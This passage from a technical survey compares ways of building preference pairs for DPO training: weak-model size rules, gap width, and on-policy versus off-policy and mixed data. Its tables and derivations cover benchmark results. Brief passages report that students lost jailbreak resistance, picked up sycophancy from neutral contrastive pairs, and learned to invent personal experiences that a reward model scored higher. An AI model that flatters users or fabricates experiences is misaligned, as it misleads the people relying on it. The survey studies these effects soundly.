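| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The lead of 0.4 points over the original data is too small to show that the weak pairs were better. Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds for their top setup, following the Tülu 3 developers' practice. The result does show that pairs built with two small models and a size rule can match pairs built with a pool of strong models and a strong judge. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data. With SimPO, a preference loss that uses no reference model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 62.4, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on DPO.

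On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the student improved from 31.2 to 42.6 but remained below one of its teachers, Qwen 2.5 3B, which scored 63.1. The student may simply have picked up some of that model's skill. About a third of the rise in the average score came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

Grade-school arithmetic problems give cleaner evidence. The student initially scored 76.0% on them, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7% and Llama 3.2 1B scored 44.4%. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's raised its score to 81.5%, well above either model's. Imitating the 3B answers lowered its score to 70.3%, and imitating the 1B answers lowered it to 46.4% (Geng and Lambert, 2026, *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides on the work and its later use).

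Geng and colleagues also read through pairs from the Qwen 3B and 1.5B models to see how the responses differed. In one, a student brings 30 cupcakes for her class of 27 (herself included), a teacher and an aide, but three students are away. The 3B model counts 26 people and gets four left over. The 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and gets six. In other pairs, the larger model gave more detail, or explained its reasoning where the smaller one gave only an answer. The researchers found no single difference common to all the pairs.

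The size rule was a fairly good guide to which answer was better. GPT-4o's labels matched it on 80.5% of the pairs from the Qwen 3B and 1.5B models, while Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4's judgments match those of human annotators about 65% of the time. When they retrained with GPT-4o's labels instead, the average was 62.9, slightly lower than with the size rule. Most of the shortfall was on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, and the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer.

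### How wide the gap has to be

To vary the gap, the researchers built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and each dataset's gap was the difference between its two models' average scores. The researchers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset.

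Wider gaps produced better students until the gap reached about 0.55 points, after which the gains leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Its chosen answers averaged 4.44 points, against 3.98 for Qwen 3B's, but both datasets had gaps above 0.55 and produced about the same result. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains than expected from their gap. Geng and colleagues conclude that once the chosen answers are about as good as the student's, the gap matters more than their quality. Pan and colleagues' results conflict with this conclusion.

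Two datasets left the student worse than it was with no preference training. Both used the 72B model's answers as chosen and either the 32B or the 14B model's answers as rejected. During training, the student became less likely to give either answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because DPO is then making good behavior less likely.

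This apparent evidence against close pairs can't settle much about a policy's own outputs, because the student wrote neither answer. The size rule is also likely to be wrong more often when two models are nearly equal, so the close pairs probably had noisier labels. Accurate labels on the same pairs might have produced a different result.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

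Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each prompt is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the two possible answers are the labels 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 when $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle \ge 0$, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector of length one. A model is a vector $\theta$ that labels prompts by the same rule, with $\theta$ in place of $\theta^*$.

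A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. The cosine of that angle is the model's alignment, $\alpha$, and the model's accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. Every label is correct when $\alpha = 1$, and accuracy is at chance when $\alpha = 0$.

One teacher, $\theta_c$, supplies the chosen labels, and a weaker one, $\theta_r$, supplies the rejected labels. The student, $\theta_0$, learns to raise the probability of the first teacher's label and lower that of the second. For a single point, the resulting update is proportional to

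$$(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

When the teachers agree on a point, the update is zero, so the student learns only from points where they disagree. The average update over all points is proportional to $v=\theta_c-\theta_r$, with both vectors scaled to length one. $\theta_c$ contributes its alignment $\alpha_c$ in the direction of the truth, and subtracting $\theta_r$ removes $\alpha_r$. The difference, $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, is positive whenever the first teacher is better, no matter how weak both are.

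But $v$ also contains the teachers' errors, which could reinforce the student's own. The student improves at first if and only if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle\theta_0^{\perp},v^{\perp}\rangle>0$$

Here the student's vector also has length one, and $\perp$ marks the part of a vector perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which contains that vector's errors. The first term is the useful signal. The second measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing errors.

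Suppose the chosen and rejected teachers have alignments of 0.5 and 0.3 and the student has 0.7. Their accuracies are then about 67%, 60% and 75%, so the student is more accurate than either teacher. The useful term is $0.2\times0.51=0.102$. In the worst case, the chosen teacher makes the same errors as the student and the rejected teacher makes the opposite ones. The spurious term is then 0.91, nearly nine times the useful term, and training makes the student worse.

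If the errors are unrelated, the spurious term is very unlikely to outweigh the signal in high dimensions, because two random directions there are nearly at right angles. In this example, the spurious term has a typical size of about 0.064 in 100 dimensions and outweighs the signal for about 6% of teacher pairs. In 1,000 dimensions its typical size is 0.020, a fifth of the signal. In Geng and colleagues' own example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

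The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If all the errors in the first example are exactly unrelated, moving along $v$ can raise the student's alignment from 0.700 to at most 0.704, or its accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Moving twice that far cancels the gain. If training continued indefinitely, the student's accuracy would approach 55%, below that of either teacher. The "sweet spot" in training length that Geng and colleagues describe is narrow in this case.

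Teachers that share errors can do better, because shared errors cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. If the teachers' error directions had a cosine of 0.9 with each other and still 0 with the student's, the best possible gain would be about 1.7 points. This may be one reason to take both answers from the same model family, as Geng and colleagues did. This vector model leaves out most of what happens in a language model, including the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

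### What else separates the two answers

The theorem treats the teachers' errors as random. But two real models also differ in habits that have little to do with quality, and when the same two models produce every pair, those differences recur across the whole dataset. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that these differences can overwhelm the useful signal.

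Take a feature such as bullet points, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the larger and smaller models' answers that contain it. Someone who always guessed that the answer with bullet points was the chosen one, and tossed a coin when both or neither had them, would be right with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

Suppose the larger model's answer is always labeled as better. If the larger model used bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, then picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing at random when both or neither had them, would be right 75% of the time without considering the content. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut, but drawing on many models can, because the model that uses more bullet points is then sometimes the worse one.

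Curci and colleagues tested the size rule on the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from one larger and one smaller model. When Qwen3-4B's answers were preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, three of the six student models improved slightly and three got worse, while the original data improved all six. They also tried four other pairs of models on four of the students. The table shows changes in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

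| Student | Original judged data | Average of five fixed pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

For the last column, nine models were sorted into three tiers by benchmark score, and each pair was drawn from two different tiers. This helped three of the four students but recovered less than half of the lost performance. Using a judge seems to add a benefit that variety alone doesn't, although the original data also came from a different set of models, which may explain some of the difference.

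The students learned to tell the fixed pairs apart, but their benchmark scores barely moved. During training, they ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one more often than with the original data, a difference of about 27%. They may have used length as a shortcut, since Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such bias and still performed poorly, but their chosen and rejected answers could be told apart by simple formatting. On arithmetic problems, a classifier that saw only features such as bold type and answer markers scored 83% at telling chosen from rejected answers for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance.

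Curci and colleagues found only correlations. They didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, so they haven't shown that the shortcuts caused the poor results. It's also unclear why their findings differ so much from Geng and colleagues'. In the most successful weak dataset, which preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so the student couldn't gain simply by writing more. The students and benchmarks also differed, and Curci and colleagues didn't use AlpacaEval 2, which accounted for much of the gain on Tülu. Whatever the explanation, a size rule that works for one pair of models may not work for another.

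The two models can also differ in ways that a developer wouldn't want to teach. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers) than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After training on their pairs, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, lower than the 79.1 it reached with the original Tülu data. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student became less safe because the preferred answers in those pairs came from the less safe model.

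That can't be the whole explanation, because training on pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B also lowered the student's score, to 82.0, even though the 3B model resists jailbreaks better than the 1B. Geng and colleagues think the prompts, which all these datasets share, may have caused the general decline.

A related risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a student can learn it from pairs that favor a larger model's response over a smaller one's, including Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, even when the data are unrelated to agreeing. Checking the pairs for bad content wouldn't catch this, because the trait lies in a consistent difference between the two models.

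### Use in released models

Developers of open models have adopted pairs with wide gaps, though usually alongside other methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the preference data for its reasoning models as "high-contrast". The developers applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning improved the models more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

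The Olmo 3 developers first tried to improve their preference data by using stronger models to write the answers. This brought no gain on its own, but widening the gap between the answers in each pair did. According to Geng and Lambert, the developers' final recipe added weak models' answers to the pool that the judge scored, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and included extra pairs labeled by the size rule. Curci and colleagues report that the developers found judged pairs and size-rule pairs complementary, with neither strictly better. These results support using pairs with wide gaps, including for a 32-billion-parameter model, but not the stronger claim that a developer can do without a judge.

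Geng and Lambert also list problems that the original experiments hadn't revealed. Models trained on other models' answers sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Another model scored better on hallucination benchmarks but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they traced to a length bias. A weaker fine-tuned checkpoint could also end up far ahead of the best one after DPO. A result from a single preference-training experiment may therefore not carry over to a longer pipeline.

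Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* presents the other prominent example, a 3-billion-parameter model, with its full training recipe. Geng and Lambert say its developers arrived at a similar setup for preference data. According to BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a summary of Hugging Face's guide to training such models, the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The developers trained on these pairs with anchored preference optimization, the DPO variant that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed.

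The chosen answers in SmolLM3's preference pairs came from a model more than ten times its size. A student trained on such pairs can improve by becoming more like the larger model, so this recipe doesn't test whether a student can surpass the chosen answers. It does show that developers find pairs with an obvious gap practical when a much stronger model is available.

### What happens when the student is the strongest model

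A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to write the chosen answers. It can pair its own model's answers with a weaker model's, or take both answers from weaker models. Geng and colleagues tested both options, but only on student models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

In their closest test to the frontier case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, and it gained 0.4 points. It had already been through Meta's preference training, as a frontier developer's current policy usually has. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is the same size, gained 6.2 points from its best weak pairs. It had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so it probably had more to gain. The two figures also come from different sets of benchmarks.

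The theorem also predicts smaller gains for better students, because its useful term contains the factor $1-\alpha_0^2$. With the same two teachers, raising the student's alignment from 0.7 to 0.95 cuts that term from 0.102 to about 0.020.

When the student itself supplies the chosen answers, the condition becomes stricter. The result for random teachers no longer applies, because one teacher's errors are now exactly the student's own. Putting $\theta_c=\theta_0$ into the condition and simplifying gives

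$$\alpha_r < s\,\alpha_0$$

where $s$ is the cosine between the student and the weaker model. If the student's alignment is 0.7 and the weaker model's is 0.3, $s$ has to be above 0.43. Two models with unrelated errors would have an $s$ of only $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, so training the student to prefer its own labels would make it worse. The weaker model is right more often than chance, and moving away from it means moving away from some of what it gets right.

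Training on such pairs helps only if the weaker model makes many of the student's mistakes in a more pronounced form. That is plausible for a smaller model from the same family trained in a similar way, and it may be why the Llama experiment worked. It is less plausible for a model so weak that it fails in ways the student never does. Choosing a much weaker model to widen the gap could therefore make the labels more reliable but the pairs less relevant to the errors a strong student still makes.

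## The case for moderate gaps, mixtures and stages

Ordinary pairs of a policy's own samples are hard to label, and pairs with an obvious gap in quality have sometimes done little to improve a policy that was already well trained. Several teams conclude that the best kind of pair depends on how good the policy already is and what task it is learning.

Most of their evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The length-controlled win rate, or win rate for short, is the percentage of these comparisons that the model wins, adjusted for answer length.

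### Moderate gaps among a policy's own answers

A developer can get pairs with almost any gap from a policy's own samples by drawing enough of them. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from four models and scored every answer with the reward model ArmoRM. The models were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a version with only supervised fine-tuning and in its developer's "Instruct" chat version.

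For each prompt, the researchers selected seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Each of the 21 possible pairings of these positions gave one dataset, with the higher-scoring answer always chosen. They ran DPO on each of the four models with each dataset.

In most cases, the best pairing was an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 23.75% to 48.18%. A close pair, with answers two and one standard deviations above the mean, raised it only to 34.63%. The usual method, which pairs the best and worst of five samples, reached 45.23%, about 3 points below the best pairing. Pairing the best and worst of all 200 samples reached only 43.11%.

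The winning pairs' gap of 4 standard deviations is moderate only in comparison with the extremes of 200 samples. If scores follow a normal curve, as Xiao and colleagues assume, the best and worst of 200 samples are about 5.5 standard deviations apart on average. The usual recipe, which pairs the best and worst of five samples, produces an average gap of about 2.3. Two samples drawn at random differ by about 1.1 on average, so the close pair fairly represents an ordinary comparison of a policy's own outputs.

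Xiao and colleagues also trained on ordinary comparisons, drawing two samples and using ArmoRM to pick the better one. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model | Before | Two samples | Best and worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned only | 7.50 | 10.69 | 16.58 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned only | 6.90 | 15.12 | 16.03 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 31.86 | 45.23 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 21.97 | 30.96 |

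Ordinary pairs helped every model. Choosing from five samples helped more, by 13 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but by less than one point for the fine-tuned Mistral.

A repeat with 400 samples per prompt shows how much freedom there is in choosing the rejected answer. These are win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
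|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| One below | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| At the mean | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| One above | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Two above | 28.42 | |

With the best answer as the chosen one, results barely change as the rejected answer moves from the mean to two standard deviations below it. Results get worse when the rejected answer is above the mean or more than two standard deviations below it. Geng and colleagues' gains also leveled off beyond a certain gap, but they didn't fall.

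The 3-point lead over the usual recipe is less secure than the 5-point lead over the extremes of 200 samples. Xiao and colleagues list a result of 48.2% that SimPO's developers reported for the usual five-sample recipe on the same model. That matches the result of Xiao and colleagues' best pairing, so small differences in training and sampling could account for the 3-point lead. The comparison with the extremes of 200 used the same samples and settings.

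Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who can't generate 200 samples use the worst of five as the rejected answer and the best of as many as they can generate as the chosen one. Win rates rose as the number of candidates for the chosen answer grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Why very small and very large gaps do worse

Xiao and colleagues explain the two failures as underfitting and overfitting. When they paired the best answer with an answer two standard deviations above the mean, the training loss hardly fell, which suggests that the model couldn't learn to tell the two apart. Pairing the best answer with the worst reduced the loss most, but the trained model gave poorer answers than one trained with a moderate gap. It had learned to separate the training pairs but little that carried over to new prompts.

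They support this with a calculation. For a large number of samples $n$, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is roughly

$$2s\sqrt{2\log n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation. They argue that extra width adds little to the training signal, because $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ flattens out. But ArmoRM's scores don't appear in the DPO loss, so the argument works only if the policy also learns to separate high-gap pairs faster, as the loss curves suggest it does.

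The gap also seems to widen too little to explain the drop. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 200 answers lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. Rejecting that answer instead of one two standard deviations below the mean widens the gap by only about 0.7 standard deviations, yet it lowered the win rate from 48.12% to 43.11% when the best answer was the chosen one. The very worst answers may have different kinds of faults, such as being garbled or off-topic. A policy could learn to avoid such answers without getting better at anything else.

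Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trace a similar failure to the DPO loss itself. Let $\pi^+$ be the policy's probability of giving the chosen answer and $\pi^-$ its probability of giving the rejected one. The slopes of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the two probabilities satisfy

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi^-}\Big/\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

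When the chosen answer is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the chosen answer's. As the rejected answer's probability, $\pi^-$, approaches zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the chosen answer's probability also approaches zero, so training mostly lowers $\pi^-$. The two answers usually share words and patterns, so the chosen answer becomes less likely too. This could explain why both answers lost probability in Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm runs.

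These slopes overstate the imbalance because they measure absolute changes in probability. The loss is equally sensitive to equal percentage changes in either answer's probability, and this sensitivity shrinks as the policy separates the two answers. A fall in the chosen answer's probability must therefore come from what the answers share.

Yan and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a small network that chose among ten answers to each of four prompts. The chosen answers at first became more likely, then less likely, while answers outside the training pairs gained probability. The researchers started answers at a probability of 0.12 to imitate on-policy data and 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. A rejected answer that starts out likely takes longer to fall to near zero, so training on it stays useful for longer. They conclude that on-policy DPO suffers less from the problem than off-policy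 DPO. The same mechanism might explain why the worst of 200 samples makes a poor rejected answer, if the policy also very rarely gives that answer.

Close pairs have a different problem: the reward model that labeled them makes errors. Suppose that error accounts for half the variance in its scores. If two answers' scores were one standard deviation apart, the higher-scoring answer would truly be better only about 76% of the time, compared with 99.8% at four standard deviations. The close pairs may have trained the policy poorly because many labels were wrong, rather than because the answers were too alike.

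The training settings may also have put close pairs at a disadvantage. Xiao and colleagues trained each model for one pass, with the same settings for all 21 datasets. If the loss on close pairs had barely changed by then, a higher learning rate or a second pass might have helped. The experiment is good evidence against using close pairs labeled by ArmoRM with a standard training recipe, but it doesn't show how well close pairs would work with accurate labels.

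### Wide variety first, own samples later

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that on-policy pairs don't suit every policy, although they should if rejected answers work best when the policy is likely to give them. They trained three models in two rounds of DPO, using either on-policy or off-policy pairs in each round. Each on-policy pair was two ordinary samples from the current policy, and the off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labeled both kinds.

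Of the three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's preference training, while Zephyr-7B, which is based on Mistral-7B, and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The table shows win rates in percent.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
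| Off-policy | None | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | None | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama always gained more from its own samples. Phi-2 always did better with UltraFeedback, though its scores hardly moved. Zephyr did better with UltraFeedback in the first round but much better with its own samples in the second. The order also mattered for Zephyr, which reached 33.28% with off-policy pairs first and only 22.22% with on-policy pairs first.

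Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, preference injection, the policy rarely gives good answers, so comparing its own samples teaches it little about what good answers look like. It needs varied pairs from elsewhere. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy often gives good answers and needs high-quality examples to refine them.

To check that the results depend on the data's variety and quality rather than on whether the data are on-policy, they trained Zephyr on pairs of answers sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but, like on-policy pairs, consisted of two similar answers. A GPT-4 judge preferred Llama's answers to UltraFeedback's chosen ones about 59% of the time. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own samples and 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After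 a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples and 3.0 for more UltraFeedback.

This control makes it unlikely that Zephyr's better early results with UltraFeedback had much to do with who wrote the answers, but it doesn't clearly identify variety as the cause. Sun and colleagues measured "diversity" as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair, which measures contrast within pairs. UltraFeedback's pairs also come from models of very different strengths, so their quality gaps are probably wider. Zephyr could equally have done better at first because an undertrained policy benefits from a wide gap.

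### A test for when to switch

Sun and colleagues also propose a cheap way to tell which stage a policy is in. They imagine an ideal distribution over answers, $\pi_G$, that reproduces the judge's preferences:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(A|x) - \log \pi_G(B|x)\big)$$

They then ask whether the policy or the source of the off-policy data is closer to this ideal. To find out, they take one answer from each and check which one's ranking of the two answers agrees with the judge's. They assume that the policy and the source each give their own answer the higher probability, so the policy agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the policy's answer.

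For each prompt, the judge compares each of two answers from the policy with each of two from the off-policy dataset, making four comparisons. The developer trains on the dataset if its answers win more often, and on the policy's own samples otherwise. With 2,000 prompts, this test takes about 3.2% as much compute as one pass of DPO over the full data.

The untrained Llama won 62% of its comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%, which matched the type of data that suited each model. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and on-policy data became better for it. Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Across the five models, each with three starting points, the test identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases, although several of the differences were below one point.

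The test's wrong prediction was for Zephyr after an on-policy round. Zephyr won 58% of comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback then raised its win rate by 8.5 points, while training on its own samples raised it by only 5.5. The test also failed in one run with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. It indicated on-policy data for Llama after an off-policy round, but Llama's win rate collapsed to 12.66%. Sun and colleagues saw no such collapse with DPO.

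The result of the test depends on the dataset and judge as well as the policy, so a policy can be in one stage for one dataset and the other stage for a second. The test also implies that developers should train a policy on outside answers whenever they are clearly better than the policy's own.

### Answers from a much stronger model

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried outside answers that were clearly better than the policy's own. For each prompt, they collected five answers from the policy and five from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far larger model. Within each set of five, they paired the answer ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest.

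A Mistral-7B model with only supervised fine-tuning reached a clearly higher win rate when trained on the larger model's answers than when trained on its own. This matches what Sun and colleagues found for Zephyr. For models with more prior training, the advantage disappeared or reversed. The last column gives results for Wang and colleagues' method, which combines the two sources.

| Policy | Qwen2.5-72B's answers | Own answers | Qwen's opening, policy's continuation |
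|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.8 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.7 | 50.4 | 56.1 |

This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' test. ArmoRM gave Qwen's answers an average score of 0.151, compared with 0.144 for Llama's and 0.147 for the larger Gemma's. Qwen's answers would probably have won most comparisons, so by that test both policies should have trained on them, yet both did better with their own. The choice of outside model made a bigger difference. Gemma-2-9B's win rate fell to 57.2% when Athene-70B's answers replaced Qwen's.

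Wang and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between quality and likelihood under the policy. They measure likelihood with a consistency weight:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v|x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability the policy gives to a token it samples itself, so a policy's own answers should score close to 1. Gemma-2-9B's own answers scored 0.91, but Qwen's scored 0.54.

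Their method takes only the first few tokens of an answer from Qwen, usually two to eight, and lets the policy write the rest. For Gemma-2-9B, this raised the average ArmoRM score from 0.147 to 0.150, compared with 0.151 for Qwen. The consistency weight fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. Asking Gemma to rewrite Qwen's complete answers raised the score slightly more but lowered the weight to 0.68, and DPO on the rewritten answers did no better than DPO on Gemma's original answers.

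A higher score from ArmoRM doesn't always mean a better answer. One prompt asks for a specific event in which "you" made a positive impact on someone's life. On its own, Gemma answered that it is a language model without personal experiences, and ArmoRM scored this 0.08. When Qwen supplied the opening "A few years ago", Gemma made up a story about tutoring a girl in math, which scored 0.23. Training on this pair would teach the policy to invent personal experiences, and a judge that favors such stories would also rate the trained policy as improved.

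Wang and colleagues also built pairs in which Qwen's answer was always chosen and the policy's own answer was always rejected. They removed pairs in which the policy's answer had the higher score, but training on the remaining pairs still produced a worse model than training on purely on-policy data. They suspect that assigning the chosen and rejected roles in advance distorts the preferences. Consistent differences in style between the two models may also contribute, as Curci and colleagues argue for other fixed pairs of models.

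### Mixing both kinds of data

A developer can also train on both kinds of pair at once. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) ran DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs, on pairs sampled from the policy, and on an equal mixture of the two. A 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork labeled the pairs, and for the on-policy ones it picked the best and worst of several samples. All three datasets had the same number of pairs.

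| Policy | Before | Off-policy | On-policy | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 |

The two pure datasets nearly tied, and the mixture beat both. It also had the highest average across eight other benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense and following precise instructions. Win rates followed the same pattern when Li and Khashabi replaced UltraFeedback with HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. The mixture also beat HyPO, which uses the policy's own samples only to measure how far the policy has drifted. HyPO's win rates with UltraFeedback were 27.91% for Llama and 18.11% for Tülu.

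The two pure datasets nearly tied overall, but their results differed by task. Compared with off-policy data, on-policy data raised Llama's win rate by 5.72 points on math prompts and 7.02 points on coding, but lowered it by 2.85 points on creative writing and 3.29 points on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi conclude that on-policy data suits tasks whose answers can be checked, while off-policy data suits open-ended tasks, where people may like different answers.

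These differences are based on few prompts. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts in 16 categories, or about 50 per category on average, so three points in an average category amount to one or two answers. The benchmark's judge also compares math and coding answers by preference, without running the code or checking the result against an answer key.

The mixture might help because answers from many models are more varied than samples from one. Li and Khashabi tested whether a policy could supply that variety by itself. They sampled from Llama at higher temperatures, which makes its choice of words more random, and the win rate fell from 26.94% at temperature 1 to 26.18% at temperature 3. When they asked Llama to make each answer different from the previous ones, training on the results gave a win rate of 21.41%, lower than before training. The reward model scored these answers lower than ordinary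 samples, so the extra variety came with lower quality.

Li and Khashabi raised the mixture's win rate further by removing poor off-policy answers. They kept the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest combined scores and mixed them with an equal number of on-policy pairs. When they trained on filtered UltraFeedback alone, selecting pairs by combined score usually worked better than selecting those with the widest gap, the least similar answers or the highest probability under the policy. Of the mixture proportions they tried, half and half worked best for both models. Pan and colleagues tested a small on-policy share.

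### Why similar experiments disagree

Three of these teams compared on-policy with off-policy data on a Llama Instruct model with 8 billion parameters, and got three different answers.

| | On-policy pairs | Off-policy pairs | On-policy win rate | Off-policy win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Two ordinary samples | UltraFeedback | 34.0 | 27.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Best and worst of five | Best and worst of five from Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 46.9 |
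| Li and Khashabi | Best and worst of several | UltraFeedback | 27.3 | 27.9 |

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" cover very different data across these studies. With the same starting model and prompts, Wang and colleagues' off-policy pairs gave a win rate 19 points higher than Sun and colleagues' did. Wang and colleagues used answers from Qwen, a much newer and stronger model than most of those in UltraFeedback, and paired the best and worst of five. Their on-policy win rate was also 14 points higher than Sun and colleagues'. Xiao and colleagues gained a similar 13 points by choosing from five samples instead of two, so much of the on-policy difference probably comes from the wider quality gap within each pair. For this model, how a team selected its pairs mattered more than whether the answers were on-policy.

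Li and Khashabi also used the best and worst samples, so selection doesn't explain their low on-policy result. They trained a slightly newer model, Llama-3.1, and set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1, a much stronger penalty than the 0.01 that the other two teams used. Neither kind of data improved their Llama model by more than 3.5 points, which left little room for a difference between the two. Li and Khashabi caution that better-tuned settings might have revealed one.

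## What a label on a close pair is worth and what it costs

One argument for close pairs is that their labels are the most informative. If one answer is obviously better, the developer knows which the labeller will pick and learns little by paying for the label. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can calculate how much a label on a close pair is worth and how much more a developer should pay for it.

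### The information in one label

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown quantity. Here the unknown is the gap $d$ between answers A and B, and the observation is one label. A labeller picks A with probability $p=\sigma(d)$. The log-probability of that label has slope $1-p$ with respect to $d$ if the labeller picks A, and $-p$ if the labeller picks B. The Fisher information is the average squared slope:

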